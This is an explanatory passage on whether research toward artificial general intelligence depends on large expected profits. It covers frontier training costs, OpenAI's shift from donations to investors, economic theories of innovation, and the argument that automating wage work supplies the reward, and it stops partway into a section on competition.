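# Does research towards artificial general intelligence need a large financial incentive, and who pays for it?

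## What the question asks and what frontier research costs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work humans do, at about human level or better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies spend billions of dollars a year on research that may lead to AGI, and people disagree about what motivates the spending. Some think only the prospect of enormous profit, mainly from automating paid work, could justify the expense. Others think scientists, governments and rival companies would continue the research without that prospect. Still others doubt that general systems will be the main source of profit, because a tool built for a single task may cover its cost sooner.

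A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which chips adjust billions of internal numbers until the program does well on examples. Inference is running the finished model for its users. Compute means both the computing work that training and inference require and the chips and data centres that supply it. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A frontier model has the highest general capability available at the time, or close to it. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains such models, either independent, like Anthropic and OpenAI, or part of a larger company, like Google DeepMind. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. For example, a program that looks for tumours in scans is narrow however good it gets.

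Definitions of AGI vary, and whether a definition includes cost matters to an investor. According to Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long*, an OpenAI employee claimed that the company's o1 model was already AGI because it beat most humans at most tasks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a far stricter test, taken from a forecasting contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. To count as "transformative AGI", a system must do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less, which the paper sets at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. A system that could do everything a lawyer does, but for $5,000 an hour, would fail this test and still count as AGI in the plain sense. It might be a scientific success with few buyers, whereas a system that met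 the $25 limit might earn its owner a fortune.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely faster

The claim that AGI "needs" a large financial reward could mean several things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another. The necessity claim is that nobody would carry the research through without the prospect of large profits. A single case in which funders who expected no profit pushed the frontier forward would disprove it. The sufficiency claim is that enough money will buy AGI, whatever else is missing. It fails if a very well-funded effort stalls for lack of ideas. The acceleration claim, which is weaker than either, is that money brings forward something that would come anyway. It is the hardest to test, because it compares the actual world with one where the research had less money, which nobody can observe.

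Roman Yampolskiy, who directs the Cyber Security Laboratory at the University of Louisville, says money is enough to build artificial general intelligence. "If you have enough money to buy enough compute, you can build it today," he told an interviewer. He conceded, Windows Central reported, that the sum would be insane and would go on all the compute in the world. Nobody can test this directly, but perhaps the closest case is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a vast body of text, used more data than any earlier model's. Yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made. One underwhelming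 model proves little, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute alone is enough.

There is better support for acceleration. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that estimates the compute, cost and capability of AI systems from public data. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds no reason to expect progress to stall if growth in the leading laboratories' compute slowed around 2029. Even if spending stayed level, the stock of chips would grow for years, chips would keep improving, and companies could do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. But level spending here means something like a trillion dollars a year across the industry, so the argument is about whether spending must keep growing, not whether large spending is needed.

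Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect treat money as both a requirement for AGI and a way to reach it sooner. They estimate about a 10% chance of a severe depression by 2043, and a 50% chance that the resulting drop in investment would delay AGI past that date. But they also list a massive expansion of chip and power production as a necessary step, and give it a 46% chance, conditional on the earlier steps. If AGI needed around a billion silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips), they think the investment would be nearly impossible to make, especially with an uncertain return. The two views are compatible, because some minimum investment may be necessary while anything above it only speeds up the research. The disagreement would then be about how high the minimum is.

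### Incentive, funding and demand

A financial incentive is the profit that a funder expects if the research succeeds. Funding is the money supplied, for whatever reason. Demand is what customers will pay for today. The three usually occur together in a mature industry, so they are easy to confuse.

A financial incentive to build AGI can exist without revenue to pay for the research, as it did at OpenAI in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told investors, "We have no current plans to make revenue," and made what he called a soft promise that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. R&D World's *AI's Spinal Tap moment* retells the episode as an admission, and it reads like one. The incentive was also unusually large and vague, with no customers behind it. A government grant, by contrast, funds research with no expectation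 of profit, and a company that pays for a coding assistant adds to a laboratory's funds without caring whether AGI ever arrives. A rise in research spending therefore does not by itself show that anyone was seeking to profit from AGI.

### How money becomes capability

A laboratory buys or rents chips, mostly from cloud companies, and runs them for weeks or months on a single training job. As compute, data and model size grow together, the model's error (how badly it predicts the next piece of text, for example) falls along a smooth and predictable curve, which researchers call a scaling law. This predictability makes it possible to finance the spending, because a laboratory can run a series of small jobs, draw the curve and estimate what a job a hundred times larger would achieve before paying for it.

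However, the curve flattens. As an invented example, each tenfold increase in compute might remove a fifth of the model's avoidable error, the part that more training could in principle remove.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Cost of the run | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 10.0 |
| 10 | $10 million | 8.0 |
| 100 | $100 million | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | 5.1 |

The error is 10 × C^(−0.097), where C is the relative compute. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million lowers the error by 2 points for an extra $9 million. Raising it from $100 million to $1 billion lowers the error by 1.3 points for an extra $900 million, which is roughly 150 times as much per point.

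Real measurements show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen only linearly, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Some of that rise came from a change of method rather than from more spending. The 14-point rate dates from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and models without that feature gained only 6 points a year. Points on the index also have no fixed price. If a few points separate a model that needs constant supervision from one that can finish a job alone, buyers may pay far more for the later points than for the earlier ones, so diminishing returns in reducing error need not mean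 diminishing returns in revenue.

Laboratories test ideas at small scale first, and then at larger scales, because a technique that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. Epoch AI gives this as the reason why experiments consume so much compute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted by Transformer that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it places the large bet.

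Staff and data make up the rest of the cost. In 2024, Epoch AI broke down the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra and found that hardware accounted for 47% to 67%, research staff for 29% to 49%, and energy for 2% to 6%. Epoch AI's later figures for Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, relayed by Awesome Capital (2026), put compute at 57% to 70% of each company's total spending. That total includes the cost of serving customers, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staff from other costs. The cost of data is even harder to determine, partly because laboratories now use their own models to generate some of it, and that expense appears in the accounts as compute.

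### What the largest training runs cost

Training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling about every five months. Epoch AI calculates that the trend among the top five models has risen by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. Laboratories achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of training has grown more slowly, at about 3.5 times a year, so compute growth outpaces cost growth by a factor of 1.43 a year. Cheaper computing explains most of the difference, because since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year.

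Older estimates still circulate but are out of date. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend held. Because that series starts before the recent boom, the difference between 2.4 and the newer estimate of 3.5 is not clear evidence that cost growth has sped up.

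Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive known training run in Epoch AI's database. It spreads the price of the chips over their working life and counts only the share that the run used up. As of July 2026, the cost was in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised the cost more than fortyfold over those three years. The most likely explanation for at least part of the gap is that the newest runs are missing from the data.

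Laboratories have largely stopped publishing what outsiders would need to work out how much computing went into training a model. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and a September 2026 copy of its key findings still listed Grok 4, released in mid-2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They did not use it for reasoning models, whose scores depend on how much computing they do while answering, so their mid-2025 list gives no number for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some of the leading models of 2026, there is no public estimate better than a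 guess.

Existing estimates come from multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values within those ranges, such as 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give 173 million chip-hours and about $350 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion, so outsiders know the cost of even a comparatively well-documented run only to within a factor of several.

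### The rest of the research bill

The final training run, which produces the model customers use, accounts for a small part of what research costs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on press reports of figures OpenAI had shown to investors. That total includes $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research, though the research figure depends on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years. About $500 million of the total went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training examples that a model writes), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

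One company in one year may not be typical. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did the same analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
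| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-organised final run does. Still, the pattern holds across companies of very different sizes.

The split between final training runs and other research spending also affects who has a reason to pay. A company that follows the leaders can skip some of their failed experiments, and might reach a similar result for a fraction of the original cost. If so, final runs should make up a larger share of followers' spending. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for a single video model, without which it drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which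 seems right for three data points. If the prediction did hold, the leader would be paying for knowledge that its competitors get cheaply, and would need a larger expected profit to make the spending worthwhile.

A company can spend more on research even when its final training run is smaller. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI, working from uncertain press projections, put the company's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI limited the size of the run partly because it was short of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips and tied up about half of OpenAI's stock for three months, when the company also needed those chips for experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of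 2025, so 200,000 chips would have been about an eighth of its stock.

Whole-company spending has grown accordingly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and customers in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. The infrastructure the largest laboratories now plan costs far more than their current profits could cover, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), but it concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

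The supply of chips may limit growth sooner. At the end of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years, leaving little room to increase their share. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year after that, the industry would have to more than double its annual capital spending each year, from a base of around a trillion dollars. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

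## The case that a large financial reward is needed

People who believe that AGI research depends on the prospect of large profits usually reason from three premises:

1. Progress at the frontier takes compute on a growing scale.
2. The cost exceeds what donors and grant-makers give.
3. Anyone else with enough money will pay only for an expected return.

Proponents conclude that the research would stall without a large expected return. Epoch AI's measurements support their premise about compute, at least for the methods that laboratories use today. It is harder to establish what donors and investors would do. The most informative case is OpenAI, whose founders tried to pay for AGI research with donations before they turned to investors.

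### The investor's condition

An investor who cares only about the average outcome will fund a project if

p × V > C

where C is the cost, p is the probability of success, and V is what the investor receives if the project succeeds. A $10 billion programme with a 10% chance of success needs a payoff above $100 billion. If the chance is 1%, the payoff has to exceed $1 trillion. A $10 billion toll bridge that is almost certain to work needs to return only a little more than $10 billion. So the reward for AGI has to be large because the odds are poor as well as because the research is expensive.

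Waiting raises the payoff investors need. Investors who could earn 15% a year elsewhere and expect to wait ten years need about four times as much as they would without the wait (1.15^10 ≈ 4.05). At 5% a year, the multiplier is 1.63. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) describes OpenAI as a product of the 2010s, when interest rates were close to zero and investors readily backed companies that had a grand story and no business plan. The arithmetic gives that view some support, since distant payoffs are worth more when interest rates are low.

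Paying in stages lowers the expected cost. Suppose the programme's first stage costs $1 billion and has a 20% chance of a promising result, after which the remaining $9 billion has a 50% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 10%, but four times out of five the investor stops after the first stage. The expected cost is $1 billion plus a fifth of $9 billion, or $2.8 billion.

| Terms of the $10 billion programme (10% chance of success) | Payoff needed |
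|---|---|
| All the money committed at the start, no wait | $100 billion |
| Ten-year wait, 5% a year available elsewhere | $163 billion |
| Ten-year wait, 15% a year available elsewhere | $405 billion |
| Two stages, no wait | $28 billion |

Scaling laws make it easier for investors to pay in stages, and those who do need a much smaller prize than the simple version of the condition implies.

V also includes only the part of the benefit that the investor keeps. If AGI were worth $2 trillion to the world and its makers kept 5% of that, V would be $100 billion, and the programme would only break even. A donor who wanted everyone to benefit would count the whole $2 trillion and consider the same programme an excellent use of money. In principle, donors therefore have more reason than investors to fund research that is hard to profit from. The argument that a large financial reward is needed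 relies on the claim that, in practice, donors don't have enough money or won't give enough.

### What donors gave OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. At its launch, it said that Elon Musk, a co-founder, had committed to giving as much as $1 billion eventually, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, OpenAI (2024) put its total cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud companies added credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud.

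At first OpenAI's founders did not think they needed billions. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk Wanted an OpenAI For-Profit*, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in February 2016 that the field lacked key ideas and that large clusters of chips mattered less than the people who produced ideas. By June 2017, while the team was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, he had changed his mind. Researchers had learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, and he estimated that a competitive laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, but that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

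His immediate request was much smaller. He wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million for the chips and $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. The case for a new source of money depended on a forecast of later costs.

In January 2018 Greg Brockman wrote to Musk about his talks with possible funders. Some were willing to donate, he said, and there was "very large appetite for investments from those people". This is unusually direct support for the necessity argument, because the people were the same and only the terms differed. Musk had been more pessimistic about donors. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI released in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk predicted that donors would run away when they saw the $10 billion figure.

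But according to the same notes, the need for 2018 was no more than $150 million, and "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Sam Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. The non-profit announced GPT-2, a direct ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in February 2019, a month before it created a company that could take investment. So donations could still pay for frontier work in 2018, though the founders expected them to fall short soon. The Mendocino Voice reports Altman's later testimony that they did. He said that after Musk stopped giving $5 million a quarter, he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, when the mission called for hundreds of millions and then billions.

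The founders also discussed alternatives to outside investors. Musk proposed folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which would have given it an immediate budget of $1 billion. For a time the founders considered selling a new digital currency to raise $10 billion. In July 2017, Brockman planned for OpenAI to become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at an unspecified later date. According to OpenAI, the Tesla plan failed because the team did not want to work there, and an earlier plan for a company under Musk failed because he wanted full control. These records support the claim that donations would not be enough, but they give much less support to the claim that only outside investors could have filled the gap.

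### The capped profit and its removal

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could sell stakes to investors but was controlled by the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI explained that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing in the coming years and wanted to offer its staff equity, as start-ups do. A year earlier Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay, so the prospect of profit was meant to attract researchers as well as capital.

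OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the non-profit. The company called this cap "commensurate with the risks" and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared it to the return from backing a really good, but not spectacular, start-up early. An investor offered a hundredfold return breaks even if the chance of success is 1%, or about 4% if they have to wait ten years and could earn 15% a year elsewhere.

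The first round raised more than $100 million, and Microsoft followed with $1 billion. These investors evidently accepted a limited and distant reward, even though OpenAI had no product or plans for revenue. In its 2024 account, OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it had to show that the technology could earn revenue before AGI in order to raise more, so it built its first product.

Fortune (2024) reported that under OpenAI's old structure, investors would get none of the financial benefit if the company achieved AGI, because of how it would license the technology. Read literally, this complicates the argument, because the billions OpenAI raised under those terms cannot have been a bet on profits from AGI itself. Investors were paying for a share in the products that came before it, though they may also reasonably have expected to renegotiate.

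By the end of 2024, OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted "conventional equity" at this scale. Five years earlier, it had estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. It planned to become a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It completed the change in 2025, after months of negotiation with California's attorney general. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the non-profit kept control and received a stake worth $130 billion at the time, and that the whole company was valued at $852 billion in May 2026.

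OpenAI presents this history as proof that the research needed ordinary investors, and for the amounts it wanted by 2024 that seems plausible. But by then it was competing for capital with companies that placed no limit on returns. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in one laboratory has little reason to accept capped shares in another, even if the capped return would have been acceptable without that alternative. The cap may have failed because rivals offered better terms, and if so, its removal is weak evidence of how much reward AGI research needs. The non-profit also kept control of OpenAI, even though some investors had reportedly secured the right to take back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if that control did not end in time. This further suggests that investors cared more about their returns than about who ran the company.

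### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given money for. Much of the evidence above became public because of the dispute, and both sides chose what to emphasise. OpenAI published the emails to defend itself, and Musk now runs a competitor, xAI. The messages from 2016 and 2017 were written before anyone expected a trial, so they are better evidence of what the founders believed than their later accounts.

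Both billionaires in the OpenAI trial thought that building AI would require enormous amounts of money, as O'Brien (2026) noted in *The OpenAI trial offered clues but no verdict*. Musk told the founders in December 2018 that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions every year. That agreement between opponents makes it more credible that the founders sincerely thought a charity could not pay. Their forecast could still have been wrong, since they were all predicting the cost of something nobody had built.

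On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland, California, rejected Musk's claims, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. The jurors found that he had sued after the three-year limit had passed, and they did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, Fortune (2026) reported. So no court has decided whether OpenAI was entitled to become a company, or whether it had to.

Musk's lawsuit is still going on. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal review that covers events to 10 August 2026, reports that Musk has asked for an early final judgment on the claims he lost, which would let him appeal now. The judge had not granted the request, and Musk had not filed a formal notice of appeal. His remaining claims, including allegations that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, were proceeding alongside court-ordered mediation.

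### Weak points in the argument

The premise that donors cannot give enough holds up well at today's prices. The $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 is more than 350 times all the cash its non-profit ever collected. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest charitable foundations in the world, planned to spend about $9 billion in total that year. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, already called Microsoft's $1 billion petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. A donor could still fund a much cheaper approach if one worked, so low-cost advances such as DeepSeek's matter to this debate.

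The premise that everyone else pays only for a return is weaker. Governments have paid for expensive research without expecting a profit, and Brockman thought AGI might end up with them. Private funders also have other motives. Merchant argues that Musk and Altman used OpenAI partly to hold back Google and gain influence in a field it dominated. If he is right, some of the early money was neither charity nor an investment in the usual sense. If "expected return" included influence or protection against a rival, the premise would be true of almost any spending and would no longer show that profit is necessary.

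The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that progress would stop rather than slow down if compute stopped growing. *Possible research/forecasting questions to understand the economic value of AGI research*, a forum post written when GPT-3 was new, considers whether the money will last. It gives a 10% chance that funding dries up because costs outgrow benefits, as some people had predicted, a 70% chance that investment shifts towards useful narrow systems, and only a 20% chance that it continues all the way to AGI. Investment has grown enormously since then, so neither the collapse nor the shift has happened yet. Even if the shift did happen, researchers would go on working with the tools and chips they had, and some of what they learned would be useful for general systems. A lack of profit might delay AGI by decades without ruling it out. This is the acceleration claim,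 and the OpenAI evidence fits it at least as well as it fits the claim that a large reward is necessary.

### Demand-pull and technology-push

Long before anyone spent billions on AI, economists disagreed about whether innovation follows what buyers will pay for (the demand-pull view) or what science has made possible (the technology-push view). The argument that AGI research needs a large financial reward is an extreme form of the demand-pull view.

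Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) is the classic argument that demand drives invention. He compared patents with investment in American industries, including the railways, over long periods. When railway companies bought more equipment, inventors patented more railway equipment, usually after a short delay. Industries that invested more also had more patents. Because patents tended to follow spending, he concluded that inventors were responding to the prospect of sales.

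In 1979 David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the studies that economists were citing in favour of demand-pull, and objected that many of them used "demand" so loosely that almost any human need would count. People's needs are practically unlimited, so they cannot explain why an invention appears in one decade and not another. Mowery and Rosenberg thought that innovation required both a market and a sufficient base of knowledge. Their objection applies to AGI. Employers would have paid handsomely in 1960 for a machine that could do any office job, but no amount of demand produced one. The change since then has been in the supply of chips, data and methods.

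Two older papers explain why private companies might underfund research even when it is worthwhile for society. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that a company cannot capture the full value of the basic research it pays for, because the results are often useful to people far from the company. He expected large firms with many kinds of products to do more of it, because they have a better chance of using a surprising result. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) added that information is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay. Arrow also noted that investors cannot fully insure against the risk of research.

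Google's researchers, for example, devised the transformer, the T in GPT, and published the design in 2017. Merchant recounts that Google had a head start of years on language models, but OpenAI was the first to reach the public with a hugely popular chatbot. Google later built successful models of its own, but it kept only part of the value of its discovery.

Nelson and Arrow's work can support either side. If companies capture only a small share of the benefit from research, the total benefit has to be immense before private investors will pay for it, which is roughly the argument for a large reward. But both economists concluded that governments or other non-commercial funders should pay for more basic research because the profit motive is a poor way to fund it, so it would be odd to cite them as proof that only the profit motive can.

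### How far drugs resemble AI

The best-known measurement of how strongly research responds to expected profit comes from medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn estimated that a 1% increase in the potential market for a category of drugs led to 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category. Because a good drug itself increases sales in its category, they needed changes in market size that drug research had not caused. They used the ageing of the American baby-boom generation, which expanded the market for drugs that middle-aged people take and shrank the market for young people's drugs.

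Later work found a much smaller effect. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), used sales data from several countries and estimated that a 1% larger market led to about 0.23% more new drugs. If these relationships held for large changes, halving the market would cut the number of new drugs by about 94% under Acemoglu and Linn's lower estimate, but by only about 15% under Dubois's. Both results support the idea that more expected profit leads to more innovation. Whether innovation would nearly disappear without it depends on which estimate is right, and neither group observed a market with no profit.

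Drug development resembles AI research in that companies spend heavily before they have anything to sell, most candidates fail, and a finished drug is cheap to copy. Companies also fund drugs in stages and drop the failures early. However, the estimates are mainly about how companies choose among diseases. When the number of older patients grows, a company can move scientists from one kind of drug to another, so a strong response within medicine does not imply that total research spending would respond as strongly. Drug companies can also predict years ahead how many patients they will have, whereas no one has a comparable forecast of the demand for AGI.

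The difference in legal protection between drug companies and AI laboratories may matter most. For years, a patent stops competitors from selling the same molecule, so a drug company can expect to keep much of the revenue from a success. AI laboratories depend largely on secrecy, but their ideas spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. A laboratory that expects competitors to catch up within months has to earn back its costs quickly or find a much larger market. For the same cost and odds of success, it needs a bigger total prize than a drug company does.

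## The case that automating professional work supplies the reward

Investors who fund AGI research for profit need a market large enough to repay them, and many see one in wages, which are employers' largest expense. A system that could do a professional's work could sell for part of the salary it replaced, and its market would grow with each occupation it learned.

The International Labour Organization (ILO, 2025), a United Nations agency, estimated that labour received 52.4% of world income in 2024, down from 53.0% ten years earlier. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), which republishes the ILO's series, explains that this share includes wages, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work. It therefore includes part of the income of self-employed farmers and shopkeepers, who have no employer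 to buy a replacement for them.

### Who makes the argument

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sets out the argument in *Keep the Future Human*. He writes that companies talk about productivity, but AGI particularly attracts them because it could replace workers one for one. In his account of their thinking, nobody will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer will pay that much to replace an employee. Capturing even a fraction of the world's labour costs would bring in trillions of dollars a year. Aguirre considers the race to do this dangerous and wants it stopped.

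The contrast between tools and replacements is a little overstated. A tool that saves a tenth of the time of someone earning $100,000 is worth up to $10,000 a year if the employer can use that time. Often the employer can't, because the time is saved in scattered half-hours, whereas leaving a job unfilled saves a whole salary.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, announced a start-up that aims to automate all work and would build simulated workplaces for AI systems to practise in. They put workers' pay at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and called the market "absurdly large". They were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary jobs rather than scientific genius, but admitted that the models of April 2025 were too unreliable, and too poor at long tasks, to earn most of it. Besiroglu said the company would concentrate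 on white-collar work first, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'*, so its near-term market was much smaller than $60 trillion. Aguirre responded that the project would be "a huge loss for most humans", as Tech Edition (2025) reported. He and the founders agree on the size of the potential reward, but this is weak corroboration because both start from total pay.

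The three founders had previously worked at Epoch AI, which built the argument into an economic model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025). In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

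Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They attributed this to the wage bill, which they put at about $50 trillion a year. AI would capture much of that if it could do every job, so reaching that point sooner is worth an enormous sum. They then looked for reasons why real spending is so much lower. Assuming that developers ignore most of the spillovers from their research barely changed the result. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks cut investment to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. They also suggested that investors might fear regulation or heavy taxes, or might know something the model leaves out.

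The most important difference may be that a planner, unlike an investor, counts the benefit to everyone, as the donor did in the earlier example of a $2 trillion prize. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how companies compete. GATE supports the claim that automating work would be worth a huge investment to the world, but it doesn't estimate how much of that benefit a laboratory would keep.

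In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic valued the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. That is about two-thirds of all labour income, so it probably covers the value of what these people produce as well as their pay. The filing describes the near-term opportunity as making workers more productive, with no mention of replacing them. Aguirre would expect this, since he thinks companies avoid the subject in public, but the wording also fits a company that mostly sells tools. Figures like this are not sales forecasts, and SpaceX had given investors one of $28.5 trillion for its own markets earlier in the year.

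### An illustrative sum

Estimating profit from a wage bill requires several assumptions. The example below takes the wage bill from published estimates, but its percentages are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| World wage bill | | $60 trillion |
| Wages saved | 5% of the wage bill automated | $3 trillion |
| Suppliers' revenue | Buyers pay 20% of the wages saved | $600 billion |
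| Suppliers' profit | 30% margin | $180 billion |

The $60 trillion is about right. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to a World Bank figure quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and 52.4% of that is $62 trillion. This check is rough because the ILO adjusts its dollar figures for differences in prices between countries.

The calculation multiplies four numbers, so halving any of them halves the profit. The 5% is the hardest to estimate, and forecasts of what AI will eventually automate range from almost nothing to almost everything. But the profit is most sensitive to the price. With a 30% margin, suppliers charge 20 cents for each dollar of wages saved and spend 14 cents on chips, power and staff. A rival's price cut does not reduce those costs, so if competition pushed the price down by a fifth, to 16 cents, the profit would fall by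 two-thirds.

| Change to the example | Profit per year |
|---|---|
| None | $180 billion |
| Wage bill of $50 trillion | $150 billion |
| 0.5% of the wage bill automated | $18 billion |
| 50% of the wage bill automated | $1.8 trillion |
| Buyers pay 14% of the wages saved, same running costs | Nothing |
| Buyers pay 16%, same running costs | $60 billion |
| Buyers pay 50%, same running costs | $1.08 trillion |

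A 30% margin is generous by current standards. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter post by thezvi, cites a Bloomberg report that the company had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter, on revenue of $16.8 billion. At that margin, the $600 billion in the example would leave a profit of $66 billion. Laboratories might earn more if they spent much less on the next model, but they might then soon have nothing competitive to sell.

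In this example, suppliers with $600 billion in revenue and a 30% margin have costs of $420 billion, well below the roughly $1 trillion that the industry now invests each year. To cover $1 trillion at the same price and margin, they would have to automate about 12% of the world's wage bill. Some of this investment does not depend on replacing workers, since the same data centres also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services.

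### What competition leaves

The main objection to the wage-bill argument is that competition passes most of the gain to buyers. If several laboratories can do the same work, they will undercut one another until the price is close to the running cost. Law firms and their clients would get cheaper contracts, and the laboratories would get very little.

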